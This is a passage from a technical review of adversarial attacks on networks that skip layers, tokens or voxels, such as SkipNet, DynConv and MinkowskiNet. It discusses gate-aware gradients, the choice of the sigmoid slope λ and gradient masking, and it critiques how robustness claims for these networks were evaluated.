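The attack succeeds from this starting point if λ is between about 4.2 and 35. Below that range, the slope of the soft gate is too gentle to outweigh the ordinary gradient. Above it, the slope is steep only in a region too far from the starting point to affect the attack. A tester who tried only λ = 100, because it matches the real gate most closely, would still record the input as robust, even though the attack takes the gate into account.

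### Running the smoothed network forward

BPDA keeps the real layer in the forward pass, but Tao and colleagues use the soft gate in both the forward and backward passes because they found that it worked better. Each skippable layer then passes on a blend of its output and its input, weighted by ô and 1 − ô. The attack therefore computes its perturbation on a smoothed copy of the network, so it is partly a transfer attack using a surrogate that shares the target's weights.

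Athalye and colleagues warn against replacing a hard-to-differentiate layer in both passes. When they did so, their attack on PixelDefend stopped working and their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. One likely reason the results differ for gates is that the output of a hard-gated network jumps. Smoothing the forward pass turns each jump into a ramp that an attack can climb in small steps, whereas improving only the derivative leaves the jump in place. However, smoothing also gives the later layers blended features that the real network never produces, and the mismatch can grow with every layer.

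Because of that mismatch, the final perturbed input has to be tested on the real network. In the worked example with λ = 10, the smoothed margin at x = 0.1 is +0.17, so the surrogate classifies the input correctly even though the real network gets it wrong. Testing only on the surrogate would count this successful attack as a failure. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) uses a cruder surrogate, which holds the route through the network fixed while computing the perturbation, but it also measures accuracy with the complete routing rule. It cautions that fixed-route gradients may deviate substantially once an attack has crossed a routing boundary.

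### Choosing λ

For a gate whose score is a distance d from its threshold, the derivative of the sigmoid is largest when the slope λ is about 1.54/d. Doubling the distance therefore halves the best slope. In the example, d is 0.1, so the best λ is about 15.

A small λ can weaken the attack by steering it towards a gate that it cannot switch within its budget. Suppose the budget in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.2, so x could range only from 0.25 to 0.35. With λ = 10, the attack would still move left and end at 0.25, with the gate on and a margin of 0.75. The ordinary attack would end at 0.35 with a margin of 0.65, which is closer to a misclassification. A sensible λ is small enough for the attack to respond to gates within the budget and large enough for it to ignore those beyond it.

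Tao and colleagues searched for the best λ in each setting. For images they tried values from 0.0001 to 40 and found that a small λ worked best when the attack took one large step, as the rule about distance would suggest. They also tested the attack on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. With a budget of half a centimetre per point, the network's segmentation score (lower means a stronger attack) was 46.1 with λ = 5 and 24.4 with λ = 25. With a budget of five centimetres, the score was 9.2 with λ = 5, slightly worse for the attacker than the 8.7 from the ordinary gradient, and 2.8 with λ = 15. A bad choice of λ can therefore weaken the attack more than Tao and colleagues suggest when they say that the results do not vary much with λ, although their description is fair for some of the range.

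At the lowest value, 0.0001, the slope is so small that the soft gate stays within 0.001 of 0.5 for every score between −40 and 40. Unless the scores are enormous, every skippable layer then runs at about half strength and the gate term almost vanishes. If such an attack beats the ordinary gradient, it is more likely because the half-strength network is a good surrogate than because the attack uses information about the gates. The result would still show that the target is vulnerable, but it would not confirm that a missing gate term had protected it.

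A single λ is also a compromise, because the scores of different gates may have quite different spreads. Attacks on spiking neural networks face the same problem. A spiking neuron sends a pulse when its internal potential passes a threshold, so computing a gradient through it also requires a smooth substitute. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the substitute used in training may give a false sense of security, and it tries several substitutes in turn until an attack succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the substitute to each neuron's potential. For a gated network, the simplest equivalent is to try perhaps half a dozen values of λ on each input and count the input as robust only if every attack fails.

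### Pushing the scores directly

An attacker can avoid λ by targeting the gate's score, which usually has an ordinary derivative even though the gate does not. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this against object trackers for drone video that skip some layers to save time. They record the sign of every gate's score on the clean frame, then train a second network to produce perturbations that push each score towards the opposite sign. This tends to reverse the tracker's decision to run or skip each layer.

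On one benchmark, this reduced the tracker's precision, a measure of how well it stays on its target, from 84.3 to 16.1. Without the part of its objective that concerns the gates, the attack reduced precision only to 52.7. This difference overstates what an attacker gains from knowing about gates. RTAA, an older attack that optimises each frame against the tracker's output and has no gate objective, reduced precision to 19.0 on the same benchmark with a slightly larger budget. Liang and colleagues' attack beat RTAA by 4 to 18 points on the five other benchmarks. It also ran more than ten times faster.

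An attack that tries to reverse every gate may make some changes that help the network. Liang and colleagues compensate by adding objectives that disrupt the tracker's features and its final response. The gate-aware gradient instead weights each gate by how running its unit affects the loss, so it can leave a gate alone when reversing it would not raise the loss.

### A defence with prototypes that change

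Smoothing can fail when the hard choice affects much more than one unit. Wang's defence is such a case. An ordinary classifier ends in a fully connected layer, which multiplies the image's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang argues that this is good at separating similar classes but overreacts to small changes in the features, and that distances between features are steadier but less discriminating. The defence combines the two:

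1. The fully connected layer gives every image in a batch (the group of images that the network processes together) a provisional label, namely the class with the highest score.
2. For each class, the defence averages the features of the images that received that label. These averages are the dynamic prototypes.
3. A small trained layer mixes each dynamic prototype with a fixed one, a running average of the features of training images that truly belong to the class.
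4. Each image gets the class whose mixed prototype is nearest.

Taking the highest score is a hard choice, like a gate's. It decides which prototype an image's features contribute to, and so changes the target the defence measures the image against. For training, Wang uses the hard label in the forward pass and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, in the backward pass. An attacker can make the same substitution, a technique called BPDA. As Wang acknowledges, this supplies a gradient but leaves the forward pass discontinuous.

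Wang's Mixed Surrogate Attack computes perturbations on two substitutes and tries them on the real defence. One substitute is the fully connected layer alone, which has no prototypes and therefore no jumps. Fooling it corrupts the provisional labels the defence relies on. The other is a soft version of the whole defence, in which each image contributes to every class's prototype in proportion to its softmax probability for that class. Wang then runs the gradient-free Square Attack on the real defence, in case both substitutes give misleading gradients.

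Wang reports that early experiments, which used only dynamic prototypes, produced no real robustness. The network seemed protected because its gradient was hidden, but attacks could use the fully connected layer as a "perfectly exploitable surrogate". A later test on ImageNet supports this. Without the fixed prototypes, robust accuracy was 58.4%, practically the same as the original network's 58.3%, while the full defence reached 60.6%.

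The full defence kept some advantage on every network Wang tested, all of which had already gone through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the four networks' accuracy under attack rose from 67.7% to 69.8%, from 71.3% to 72.9%, from 58.0% to 63.6% and from 74.1% to 76.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The gains under attack were 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

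### Whether the evaluation supports the gains

Wang's evaluation is more careful than most of those that Athalye and colleagues criticised, since Wang checks for masking and reports a version of the defence that failed. But the gains are only about two points, so a small error could account for them, and the evaluation has several gaps.

Sampling error is the least of these concerns. Wang attacked 2,500 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a quarter of each test set. The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is ten images and could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 58.0% to 63.6% is 140 images and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

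Wang also cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, as too weak to matter. Wang estimates that these changes make the reported accuracies about 0.5 points too high, but argues that they do not affect the comparison because every model was attacked with the same settings. That would follow if the models were equally hard to attack. But a defence that misdirects gradients may take more steps to break than an ordinary classifier, and a short attack would then overstate the defence's robustness.

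Wang discusses a form of BPDA that runs the real defence forward and the soft version backward, but neither part of the final protocol does this. The protocol uses the soft version in both passes, which Athalye and colleagues found much weaker in two of their cases. That may work better here, as it did for Tao and colleagues, but an attacker would try both methods.

The measured accuracy also depends on how the attacks are combined. Wang defines the result as the lowest accuracy under any one attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the images, the first method gives 90% and the second 80%. On CIFAR-10, the gain from 67.7% to 69.8% would disappear if switching to the second method added about 50 more errors for the defended network than for the original one.

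Finally, the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) examined defences that adapt to the test inputs they receive, and broke one by attacking the models the adaptation could produce. An attacker who chose several images in a batch could move Wang's prototypes in a similar way. Wang fine-tuned with batches of 64, so at most 64 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes could have a dynamic prototype in any one batch. An image that is alone in its provisional class becomes its own dynamic prototype, which tends to confirm whatever label the fully connected layer gave it.

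Past results are a reason for doubt. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined nine defences that adapt during use and found that none improved significantly on static ones. More encouragingly, a method in the 2021 paper that failed alone gave a nontrivial improvement when combined with adversarial training, as Wang's fixed and dynamic prototypes do. Part of Wang's largest gains may well survive a stronger test. The gains of one or two points remain unproven until someone attacks the real defence with BPDA, for the full number of steps, and counts every image on which any of the attacks succeeds.

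## Image classifiers that skip layers or pixels: measured attack success

Tao and colleagues tested the gate-aware gradient on two image classifiers, SkipNet, which skips whole layers, and DynConv, which skips individual locations within a layer. The gate-aware gradient caused many more errors than the ordinary gradient in single-step attacks, but the two did almost equally well in attacks with many steps. It is uncertain how much of the single-step advantage comes from information about the gates.

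### How SkipNet and DynConv decide what to run

Both classifiers are modified ResNets, or residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the feature it receives. *SkipNet* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) puts a small gating network in front of each block. In its standard form, the gating network averages each channel (a grid of numbers covering the image) of the feature, condenses the averages into ten numbers, and feeds these to an LSTM, a small network with a memory, which outputs the probability of running the block. The block runs if this probability is at least 0.5. All the gates share one LSTM, so each decision can depend on earlier ones. SkipNet used 50% less computation on CIFAR-10 and 30% less on ImageNet while staying within about half a percentage point of the original networks' accuracy.

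These gates work on averages over the whole image, so random restarts should rarely flip them, but an attack that pushes an average in one direction can flip them.

DynConv makes a separate decision for each location. Verelst and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Dynamic Convolutions*, add a mask unit to each block, which computes a score for every position in the feature. The block's filters run only where the score is positive:

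$$X_{b+1} = r\big( F(X_b) \circ G_b + X_b \big)$$

Here F is the block's correction, G_b is the mask of zeros and ones, ∘ is multiplication at each location, and r is an activation function. At a skipped location the correction is zero, but the block still adds its input, so the location keeps its feature. Closing a gate therefore removes a correction at one location, whereas in SkipNet it removes a correction from the whole image. Running every location would give the best accuracy, so DynConv's training penalises departures from a chosen computation budget.

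SkipNet and DynConv both needed soft gates for training, and an attacker can reuse these gates to apply BPDA. SkipNet's training starts with hard gates in the forward pass and soft ones in the backward pass, then refines the gates by reinforcement learning with a reward for skipping. DynConv's training also uses hard gates in the forward pass and soft ones in the backward pass. It adds random noise to the gate scores, but drops the noise for the last fifth of training and at inference. DynConv's soft gate is a sigmoid with a slope λ of 1.

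Wang and colleagues also tried training with soft gates in both passes and switching to hard gates afterwards. Accuracy was poor because the weights had not adapted to hard gates. The same weights can behave quite differently with soft and hard gates. This matters for Tao and colleagues' attack, which uses soft gates on a network trained for hard ones.

### Attacks with a single step

In 2022, Tao and colleagues published the results of attacks on SkipNet and DynConv. For CIFAR-10, SkipNet was based on ResNet-110 and DynConv on ResNet-32. For ImageNet, both were based on ResNet-101. The team also attacked the corresponding static ResNets with the ordinary gradient. None of the networks had adversarial training. The tables give accuracy in per cent after one step of the fast gradient sign method, with ε in brightness levels out of 256. The first table is for CIFAR-10.

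| ε | SkipNet, ordinary | SkipNet, gate-aware | Static ResNet-110 | DynConv, ordinary | DynConv, gate-aware | Static ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 93.30 | 93.30 | 93.68 | 93.05 | 93.05 | 92.63 |
| 1 | 26.70 | 25.52 | 36.00 | 42.11 | 39.54 | 31.33 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 12.23 | 25.77 | 30.63 | 18.13 | 21.45 |
| 4 | 11.76 | 6.52 | 20.61 | 22.92 | 6.57 | 16.76 |
| 8 | 9.69 | 6.71 | 16.03 | 14.08 | 5.05 | 12.01 |

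At ε = 4, switching from the ordinary attack to the gate-aware gradient lowers SkipNet's accuracy from 11.76% to 6.52% and DynConv's from 22.92% to 6.57%. DynConv's results fit the pattern expected from gradient masking, because it looks more robust than the static ResNet-32 under the ordinary attack but much less robust under the gate-aware attack. SkipNet looks less robust than its static counterpart under both attacks, so the ordinary attack gave no reason to think that skipping layers protects the model.

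On ImageNet, the ordinary attack flatters both adaptive networks:

| ε | SkipNet, ordinary | SkipNet, gate-aware | DynConv, ordinary | DynConv, gate-aware | Static ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 77.02 | 77.02 | 76.85 | 76.85 | 77.31 |
| 1 | 10.14 | 10.09 | 11.69 | 11.31 | 9.29 |
| 2 | 9.45 | 6.82 | 10.20 | 7.84 | 8.39 |
| 4 | 11.61 | 5.35 | 11.60 | 4.52 | 10.14 |
| 8 | 15.33 | 5.25 | 14.37 | 3.36 | 12.89 |
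| 16 | 12.28 | 4.28 | 11.31 | 2.54 | 9.67 |

At ε = 8, switching from the ordinary attack to the gate-aware attack lowers SkipNet's accuracy from 15.33% to 5.25% and DynConv's from 14.37% to 3.36%. Both networks score slightly above ResNet-101 at every budget under the ordinary attack, but below it from ε = 2 upwards under the gate-aware attack. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gate-aware attack makes the adaptive networks easier to attack than the static ones. But the comparison is uneven, because they tuned λ for the adaptive networks and used a standard attack with nothing to tune on the static ones.

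On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the ordinary attack changed 12.16% of SkipNet's gates from their settings on the clean image (6.4 of the 53 skippable layers), and the gate-aware attack changed 12.68% (6.7 layers). Both attacks changed 3.87% of DynConv's gates. On ImageNet at ε = 8, the ordinary and gate-aware attacks changed 7.86% and 8.10% of SkipNet's gates, respectively (about 2.5 of 32 layers), and 7.37% and 7.66% of DynConv's.

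The gate-aware attack therefore hardly flips more gates than the ordinary one. Tao and colleagues had expected it to do better by scrambling which layers run, but concluded that whether a gate should change depends on the individual gate. SkipNet also runs different layers for animals than for man-made objects, and this difference partly survived the attack. The gate-aware attack may well flip better-chosen gates, but the two attacks would also flip about equal shares of gates if its advantage had nothing to do with gates.

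A changed gate does not always matter much. At ε = 1 on ImageNet, the ordinary attack changed 3.15% of SkipNet's gates, or one layer per image on average. Making the attack account for the gates lowered accuracy by only another 0.05 percentage points.

### Attacks with many steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) reduced every network's accuracy to 0% with either gradient, using 10 steps at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps at ε = 16 on ImageNet. A tester who used this standard attack with ordinary gradients would have found SkipNet and DynConv completely vulnerable. These networks had no adversarial training, and misclassified inputs are so common in them that the attack can find one without any information about the gates, whereas in the earlier one-dimensional example the only misclassified inputs within the budget lay beyond a gate.

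When both attacks reduce accuracy to 0%, the results can't show which is stronger. Tao and colleagues therefore made the task harder by letting BIM change only some of the pixels, with the same budgets as before. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The static columns refer to ResNet-110 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and to ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

| Pixels attacked | SkipNet, ordinary | SkipNet, gate-aware | Its static network | DynConv, ordinary | DynConv, gate-aware | Its static network |
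|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 4.62 | 4.58 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 18.68 | 18.41 | 21.26 | 28.87 | 28.16 | 16.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 50.64 | 49.95 | 54.11 | 57.75 | 56.82 | 49.21 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 6.22 | 6.16 | 6.51 | 10.60 | 10.57 | 6.51 |
| ImageNet, 1% | 23.20 | 22.96 | 24.99 | 30.66 | 29.78 | 24.99 |
| ImageNet, 0.5% | 45.64 | 45.14 | 47.37 | 51.13 | 50.36 | 47.37 |

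The gap between the two gradients is less than one percentage point in every row. The largest, 0.93 points for DynConv with 5% of the pixels, is 93 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The gate-aware gradient does better in all twelve comparisons, but this is unsurprising because its λ was chosen by a search for the best value. The search went up to λ = 40, where the soft gate is almost identical to the hard one for all but the smallest scores. That setting is nearly the same as the ordinary attack, so the best λ will seldom do worse than the ordinary attack.

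DynConv also remains more accurate than its static counterpart, ResNet-32, in this test. With 5% of the pixels, it keeps 56.82% accuracy under the gate-aware attack, while ResNet-32 keeps 49.21% under the ordinary attack. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive networks are easier to attack holds, as they state it, for single steps with a budget of at least 2, but it doesn't extend to DynConv under BIM.

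Limiting the pixels also limits how many gates the attack can change, which makes it a less fair test. With 5% of the pixels, the ordinary attack changed only 2.57% of SkipNet's gates and 0.94% of DynConv's. It is fairer to compare a single-step and a multi-step attack that changed similar shares of the gates. On DynConv, one step at ε = 1 changed 1.75% of the gates, and the gap between the gradients was 2.57 points. BIM on 10% of the pixels changed 1.51%, and the gap was 0.71 points. On SkipNet, the single-step attack changed 4.64% of the gates with a gap of 1.18 points, and BIM changed 4.18% with a gap of 0.27 points. The gap was about three quarters smaller with BIM in both networks, though the match is rough because the accuracies also differ.

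One likely reason is that BIM recomputes the gradient after every step using the gates active at that point, so if a gate flips, the old gradient is out of date for only one short step. The attack still has no gate term, but adding one rarely seems necessary in these networks. Tao and colleagues also tracked the attack on 5% of the pixels step by step, and in almost all cases the gate-aware gradient was already ahead at the start.

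Tao and colleagues' image experiments do not include an adversarially trained skipping network, so these results don't show how much the gate term would matter in one. Misclassified inputs are rarer in such a network, and a larger share of them might lie beyond a gate.

### A rise in accuracy that gates do not explain

On ImageNet, SkipNet's accuracy under the ordinary attack rises from 9.45% to 15.33% as the perturbation budget ε grows from 2 to 8. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attack must be getting worse. One possible explanation is that a longer step crosses more gate thresholds.

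But ResNet-101, which has no gates, shows a similar rise of 4.5 percentage points, from 8.39% to 12.89%, compared with 5.9 points for SkipNet and 4.2 for DynConv. The length of the single step probably causes the rise in all three, because it makes the starting gradient unreliable even in a network that always runs the same layers.

With the gate-aware gradient, the rise in accuracy disappears. SkipNet's accuracy falls from 6.82% at ε = 2 to 5.35%, 5.25% and 4.28% at the larger budgets, and DynConv's also falls steadily. The correction therefore seems to fix a fault that also occurs in ResNet-101, which has no gates. If it only restored the missing gate term, the adaptive networks should still show roughly the same rise as ResNet-101. This is a good reason to look for a second explanation, but it isn't proof, because the networks have different weights and the gate term might happen to offset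 the other fault.

### Gate information or smoothing

The other candidate is the smoothed copy of the network that Tao and colleagues use to compute their perturbations. The gains are largest with one large step, and small values of λ worked best in that setting. At the lowest values of λ, the attack is nearly an ordinary gradient attack on a network whose skippable blocks all run at half strength.

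The gradient of such a network could give a better direction for a long step. A block with input F, correction R and a gate fixed at one half outputs F + ½R(F). The gradient at the input is a sum over paths back through the network, and at each block a path goes either through the correction or around it. Halving the corrections multiplies a path's contribution by ½ for each correction on it, which gives direct paths more relative weight. A path through five corrections counts for 1/32 of its usual weight, and a path through ten for about a thousandth.

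Changing the balance between these paths also affects attacks on static ResNets. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) computed BIM perturbations on ResNet-18 and tried them on VGG19, which has a different design. Sending the gradient around the last two residual blocks instead of through them raised the success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) repeats this example and counts the self-attention blocks of transformers as residual modules too. These figures measure transfer to another network, and the same change may not improve an attack on the network itself. But an attack computed on a smoothed SkipNet also has to transfer to the real one, although those two networks are much more alike.

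The opposing argument, that a soft gate gives a useful gradient, is strongest for DynConv, which has a gate for every position in every block. The gates' scores lie at different distances from the threshold, so the gates flip one after another as a perturbation grows, and the many small jumps together approximate a slope. The ordinary gradient omits this slope, and a soft gate restores it. SkipNet has only 53 or 32 gates, so a smooth slope describes it less well. Consistent with this argument, the gain from the gate-aware gradient on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 was larger for DynConv (16.4 percentage points) than for SkipNet (5.2). On ImageNet at ε = 8, however, the gains were similar, at 11.0 and 10.1 points.

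A simple control would separate the two explanations. The attacker keeps the soft gates in the forward pass, with the same λ, but treats their values as constants in the backward pass:

$$\frac{\partial F'}{\partial X} = \hat{o} \cdot \frac{\partial H(F)}{\partial X} + (1 - \hat{o}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial X}$$

This attack uses the same smoothed network as the gate-aware attack and omits only the gate term. If it also reduced SkipNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 to about 6.5%, smoothing would account for the whole gain over the ordinary attack. If accuracy stayed near the ordinary attack's 11.8%, the gain would come from the gate term.

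Two further checks would help:

- Multiply the corrections in the static ResNet-101 by a constant, tune that constant as carefully as λ, and try the resulting perturbations on the unmodified network. If its accuracy at ε = 8 fell from 12.89% to about 5%, smoothing would be effective without any gates.
- Run the successfully attacked images again with every gate forced to its value for the clean image. Errors that remain do not depend on the flipped gates.

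Tao and colleagues released the code for their image attacks on 31 October 2023, and the first control needs only a small change to that code. For DynConv, a tester could also avoid the tuning by setting λ to 1, the value used in its training. No work published up to December 2026 appears to report any of these checks.

### Tests since 2023

Later attacks on skipping networks are mostly designed to waste computation rather than cause errors. *GradMDM* (2023) perturbs images so that SkipNet runs almost as much computation as its static counterpart, which means reopening nearly all the closed gates. Tao and colleagues' attacks changed at most about 17% of SkipNet's gates because they weren't designed to target the gates, and an attack that is can change far more of them.

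Research on attacks that increase a network's computation also bears on the choice of λ. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) explains that ILFO, an early attack of this kind, was unstable on some networks because it was sensitive to the gates. Its successor, GradAuto, balances the gradient across gates. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), GradAuto makes the adaptive network do, on average, all the computation it had saved. A gate-aware attack on accuracy could also balance the gradient across gates instead of using one λ for all of them.

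Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Some have gates that can drop tokens that seem uninformative. Goyal and colleagues compare attacks on three such designs. In one of them, A-ViT, the network adds to each token's halting score at every layer and drops the token when the total passes a threshold. The DeSparsify attack uses the gradient of these scores to keep the totals low, so that the network keeps more tokens. Its objective also includes a term that preserves the network's original answer, so its success shows that an attacker can influence which tokens are dropped, but not how many errors this could cause.

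*A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) calls the adversarial robustness of these networks underexplored. It also states that no study has compared their robustness with that of static networks, which overlooks Tao and colleagues' comparison with static ResNets. Still, the evidence is thin. No one appears to have published a repeat of their image experiments, or a test of how a gate-aware attack affects the accuracy of a token-dropping transformer. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* attacked a routed predictor with the initial route held fixed, and leaves an attack with smooth gates or BPDA to future work.

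Such a test would be useful for the transformer in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026), which gives every token a hard gate in each block. A skipped token keeps its old value, and the other tokens cannot use it in that block. Akkaya and colleagues tested the network on 100 of ImageNet's classes with 12 adversarial attacks and with random noise. With a target of running half the tokens, its average accuracy under attack was 33.3%, compared with 26.3% for DeiT-S, the static transformer it modifies.

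Most of that gain evidently comes from a second change that Akkaya and colleagues made, which lets each token take in information from its surroundings at several scales. The same design still reached 32.5% when it ran all its tokens, so skipping added only 0.8 points, little more than the variation between training runs.

The results at lower targets are harder to interpret. Accuracy under attack rose to 36.8% with a target of 40% of the tokens, 40.1% with 30% and 45.9% with 20%. But between the 50% and 20% targets, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 75.4% on clean images and from 57.8% to 48.2% on images with natural corruptions such as blur and fog. Gradient masking could produce this combination, because it hinders only attacks that follow a gradient. Running fewer tokens might also reduce an attacker's real influence on the output. An attack that used the soft gates from the network's own training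 would help distinguish between these explanations.

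## Point clouds: when moving a point changes where the network computes

Tao and colleagues measured their largest effects on point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that depth cameras and laser scanners (LiDAR) record. On one set of indoor scans, where the attacks could move each point by at most a centimetre along each axis, a network scored 55.51% under an attack using the ordinary gradient and 10.87% under one using the gate-aware gradient. On street scans, the two attacks were almost equally effective.

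### Voxels and sparse convolution

A convolution needs a grid, which a point cloud lacks, so the network divides space into small cubes called voxels. With voxels of width L, a point with coordinates $x^{pt}$ belongs to the voxel numbered floor($x^{pt}/L$), where floor rounds each coordinate down. If several points share a voxel, the standard procedure keeps one of them and assigns that point's features, such as colour, to the voxel.

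Most voxels in a scanned room are empty, because the scanner records only surfaces. A sparse convolution saves computation by producing a result only at occupied voxels. For occupied voxel m, the result is

$$f'_m = \sum_{q} W_{x_q - x_m} f_q + b$$

where the sum covers the occupied voxels q within the filter's reach, $f_q$ is the feature of voxel q, W holds the filter's weights and b is a constant offset. When the only point in a voxel moves out, the network stops computing there, and the voxel also drops out of its neighbours' sums. A point that enters an empty voxel has the opposite effect.

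SkipNet and DynConv learn their gates, but here the input sets the gates directly, and they can change only when a point crosses a voxel wall. Suppose that voxels are 2 cm wide, points are spread evenly inside them, and the attack budget ε is 0.5 cm along each axis. Along any one axis, half the points lie within 0.5 cm of a wall and can cross it. Across three axes, 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of the points can leave their voxels. With a budget of 1 cm, practically all of them can. An attack can fill an empty voxel by moving a single point into it, but to empty a voxel it has to move every point out.

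### A soft gate for a voxel

The hard gate of a voxel is 1 if at least one point lies inside and 0 otherwise. Tao and colleagues smooth this rule in two stages. They start by giving each point a degree of membership in the voxel. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the point and the voxel's centre along axis i, measured in voxel widths, so that the walls are at 0.5. The membership is a product of three sigmoids:

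$$\hat{r} = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\lambda (d_i - 0.5))}$$

With 2 cm voxels and λ = 20, a point 1 mm inside one wall and centred along the other two axes is 0.45 voxel widths from the centre of its voxel. Its membership in that voxel is therefore about 0.73, and its membership in the voxel across the wall is about 0.27. Moving the point 2 mm outwards swaps the two values.

The second stage combines the memberships of all nearby points with a smooth version of "or":

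$$\hat{o} = 1 - \prod_n (1 - \hat{r}_n)$$

If the memberships were independent probabilities, ô would be the probability that at least one point is inside. Its derivative with respect to the membership of point n is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{o}}{\partial \hat{r}_n} = \prod_{k \neq n} (1 - \hat{r}_k)$$

For a point alone in its voxel, the derivative is 1, so the gate term has its full strength. If another point sits at the centre of the same voxel, the derivative is about 0.0001 and the gate term almost vanishes. This matches the hard gate, since moving one point out does not empty a voxel that still contains another. But the attack also gets little guidance towards emptying a voxel with several points well inside it, even when the budget is large enough to move them all out.

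The smooth "or" can also make an empty voxel look occupied. Five points 1 mm outside the same wall have a membership of 0.27 each, which combine to give the empty voxel a soft gate of 0.79. A flat surface just beneath a voxel could produce this pattern.

This attack has to run convolutions at empty voxels, just as an attack on SkipNet has to run skipped layers. Tao and colleagues add only the empty voxels that a point could enter in one attack step. Where the network moves to a coarser grid, they compute each larger voxel's gate by applying the same smooth "or" to the smaller voxels it covers.

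### Results on indoor scans

The indoor experiments used a sparse convolutional network called MinkowskiNet, which assigns a class such as "chair" or "door" to every part of a scan. Tao and colleagues attacked the 312 validation scans of ScanNet (20 classes, 2 cm voxels) and one of the six areas of S3DIS (13 classes, 5 cm voxels). They used a version of BIM with 50 steps and, as a control, moved the points at random for the same number of steps.

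The table gives the mean IoU (intersection over union) over all classes, in per cent. For each class, IoU is the number of elements the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class, are assigned to it, or both. A lower value means a stronger attack.

| ε | ScanNet, random | ScanNet, ordinary | ScanNet, gate-aware | S3DIS, random | S3DIS, ordinary | S3DIS, gate-aware |
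|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 72.22 | 72.22 | 72.22 | 66.35 | 66.35 | 66.35 |
| 0.5 cm | 71.22 | 60.44 | 24.35 | 61.35 | 57.53 | 48.20 |
| 1 cm | 70.07 | 55.51 | 10.87 | 58.50 | 52.35 | 39.65 |
| 2 cm | 57.30 | 38.65 | 5.09 | 52.17 | 45.24 | 30.93 |
| 5 cm | 15.58 | 8.70 | 2.78 | 23.90 | 21.21 | 7.45 |

The gate-aware figures for ScanNet come from the final version of the paper, which a journal accepted in January 2024. The 2021 paper, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, reported slightly higher ScanNet figures (25.79% and 11.51% at the two smallest budgets) and is the source of the S3DIS results. According to the guide to the released code, *Attack of 3D Point Cloud Indoor Scene Segmentation*, the team corrected some mistakes after computing the original figures.

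The two smallest budgets are the most informative on ScanNet. Moving points randomly by up to 1 cm lowers the network's score by only about two percentage points, so nearly all the damage from an attack within that limit comes from the choice of direction. At 5 cm, random movement alone reduces the score to 15.58%, so a stronger attack can reduce it only a little further.

The effect is smaller on S3DIS, probably partly because its voxels are larger. With 5 cm voxels and a budget of 0.5 cm, only about 49% of evenly spread points can leave their voxels. But voxel size does not fully explain the difference, because the gap between the gradients differs even when the budgets are similar relative to voxel size. It is 36 percentage points on ScanNet with a budget of a quarter of a voxel (0.5 cm), and 13 percentage points on S3DIS with a budget of a fifth of a voxel (1 cm).

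The damage also varies by class. In the 2021 results for ScanNet at 1 cm, the ordinary attack lowered the IoU of bookshelves from 80.7% to 58.1%, and the gate-aware attack lowered it to 1.1%. Floors still had an IoU of 85.6% under the gate-aware attack. Tao and colleagues suggest that some classes resist because the network identifies them by their overall shape or position, which small movements of individual points do not change.

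### An absent gradient and a lagging one

An attacker who ran backpropagation through the ScanNet network would get no gradient for the points' positions, because the floor function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and the voxel features are colours, which do not depend on position. This is an ordinary shattered gradient, and it would exist even if the set of occupied voxels never changed. The network's resistance to such an attack would therefore not be evidence about lagged gradients.

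Tao and colleagues avoided that trap. For ScanNet and S3DIS, they gave the ordinary attack a differentiable path from the points to the voxel features. Their gate-aware attack computes each voxel's feature as an average of the features of nearby points, weighted by membership:

$$\tilde{f}_m = \frac{\sum_n \hat{r}_n f_n}{\sum_n \hat{r}_n}$$

The 2021 paper describes the ordinary attack's path similarly. On that path, a point moving towards a voxel's wall contributes less of its colour to that voxel. The gradient includes this effect but lags because it treats the set of occupied voxels as fixed. It still carries information, since on ScanNet at 1 cm the ordinary attack lowers the score by 14.6 percentage points more than random movement does.

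However, the gradient along that path is zero when all the nearby points have the same colour, because their weighted average stays the same however they move. A white wall would therefore give the ordinary attack almost no gradient to follow. The gradient is also zero for a voxel with only one point nearby, because the membership cancels out of the formula. The baseline's gradient is therefore close to zero on parts of a scan, and the large gap on ScanNet probably reflects both faults.

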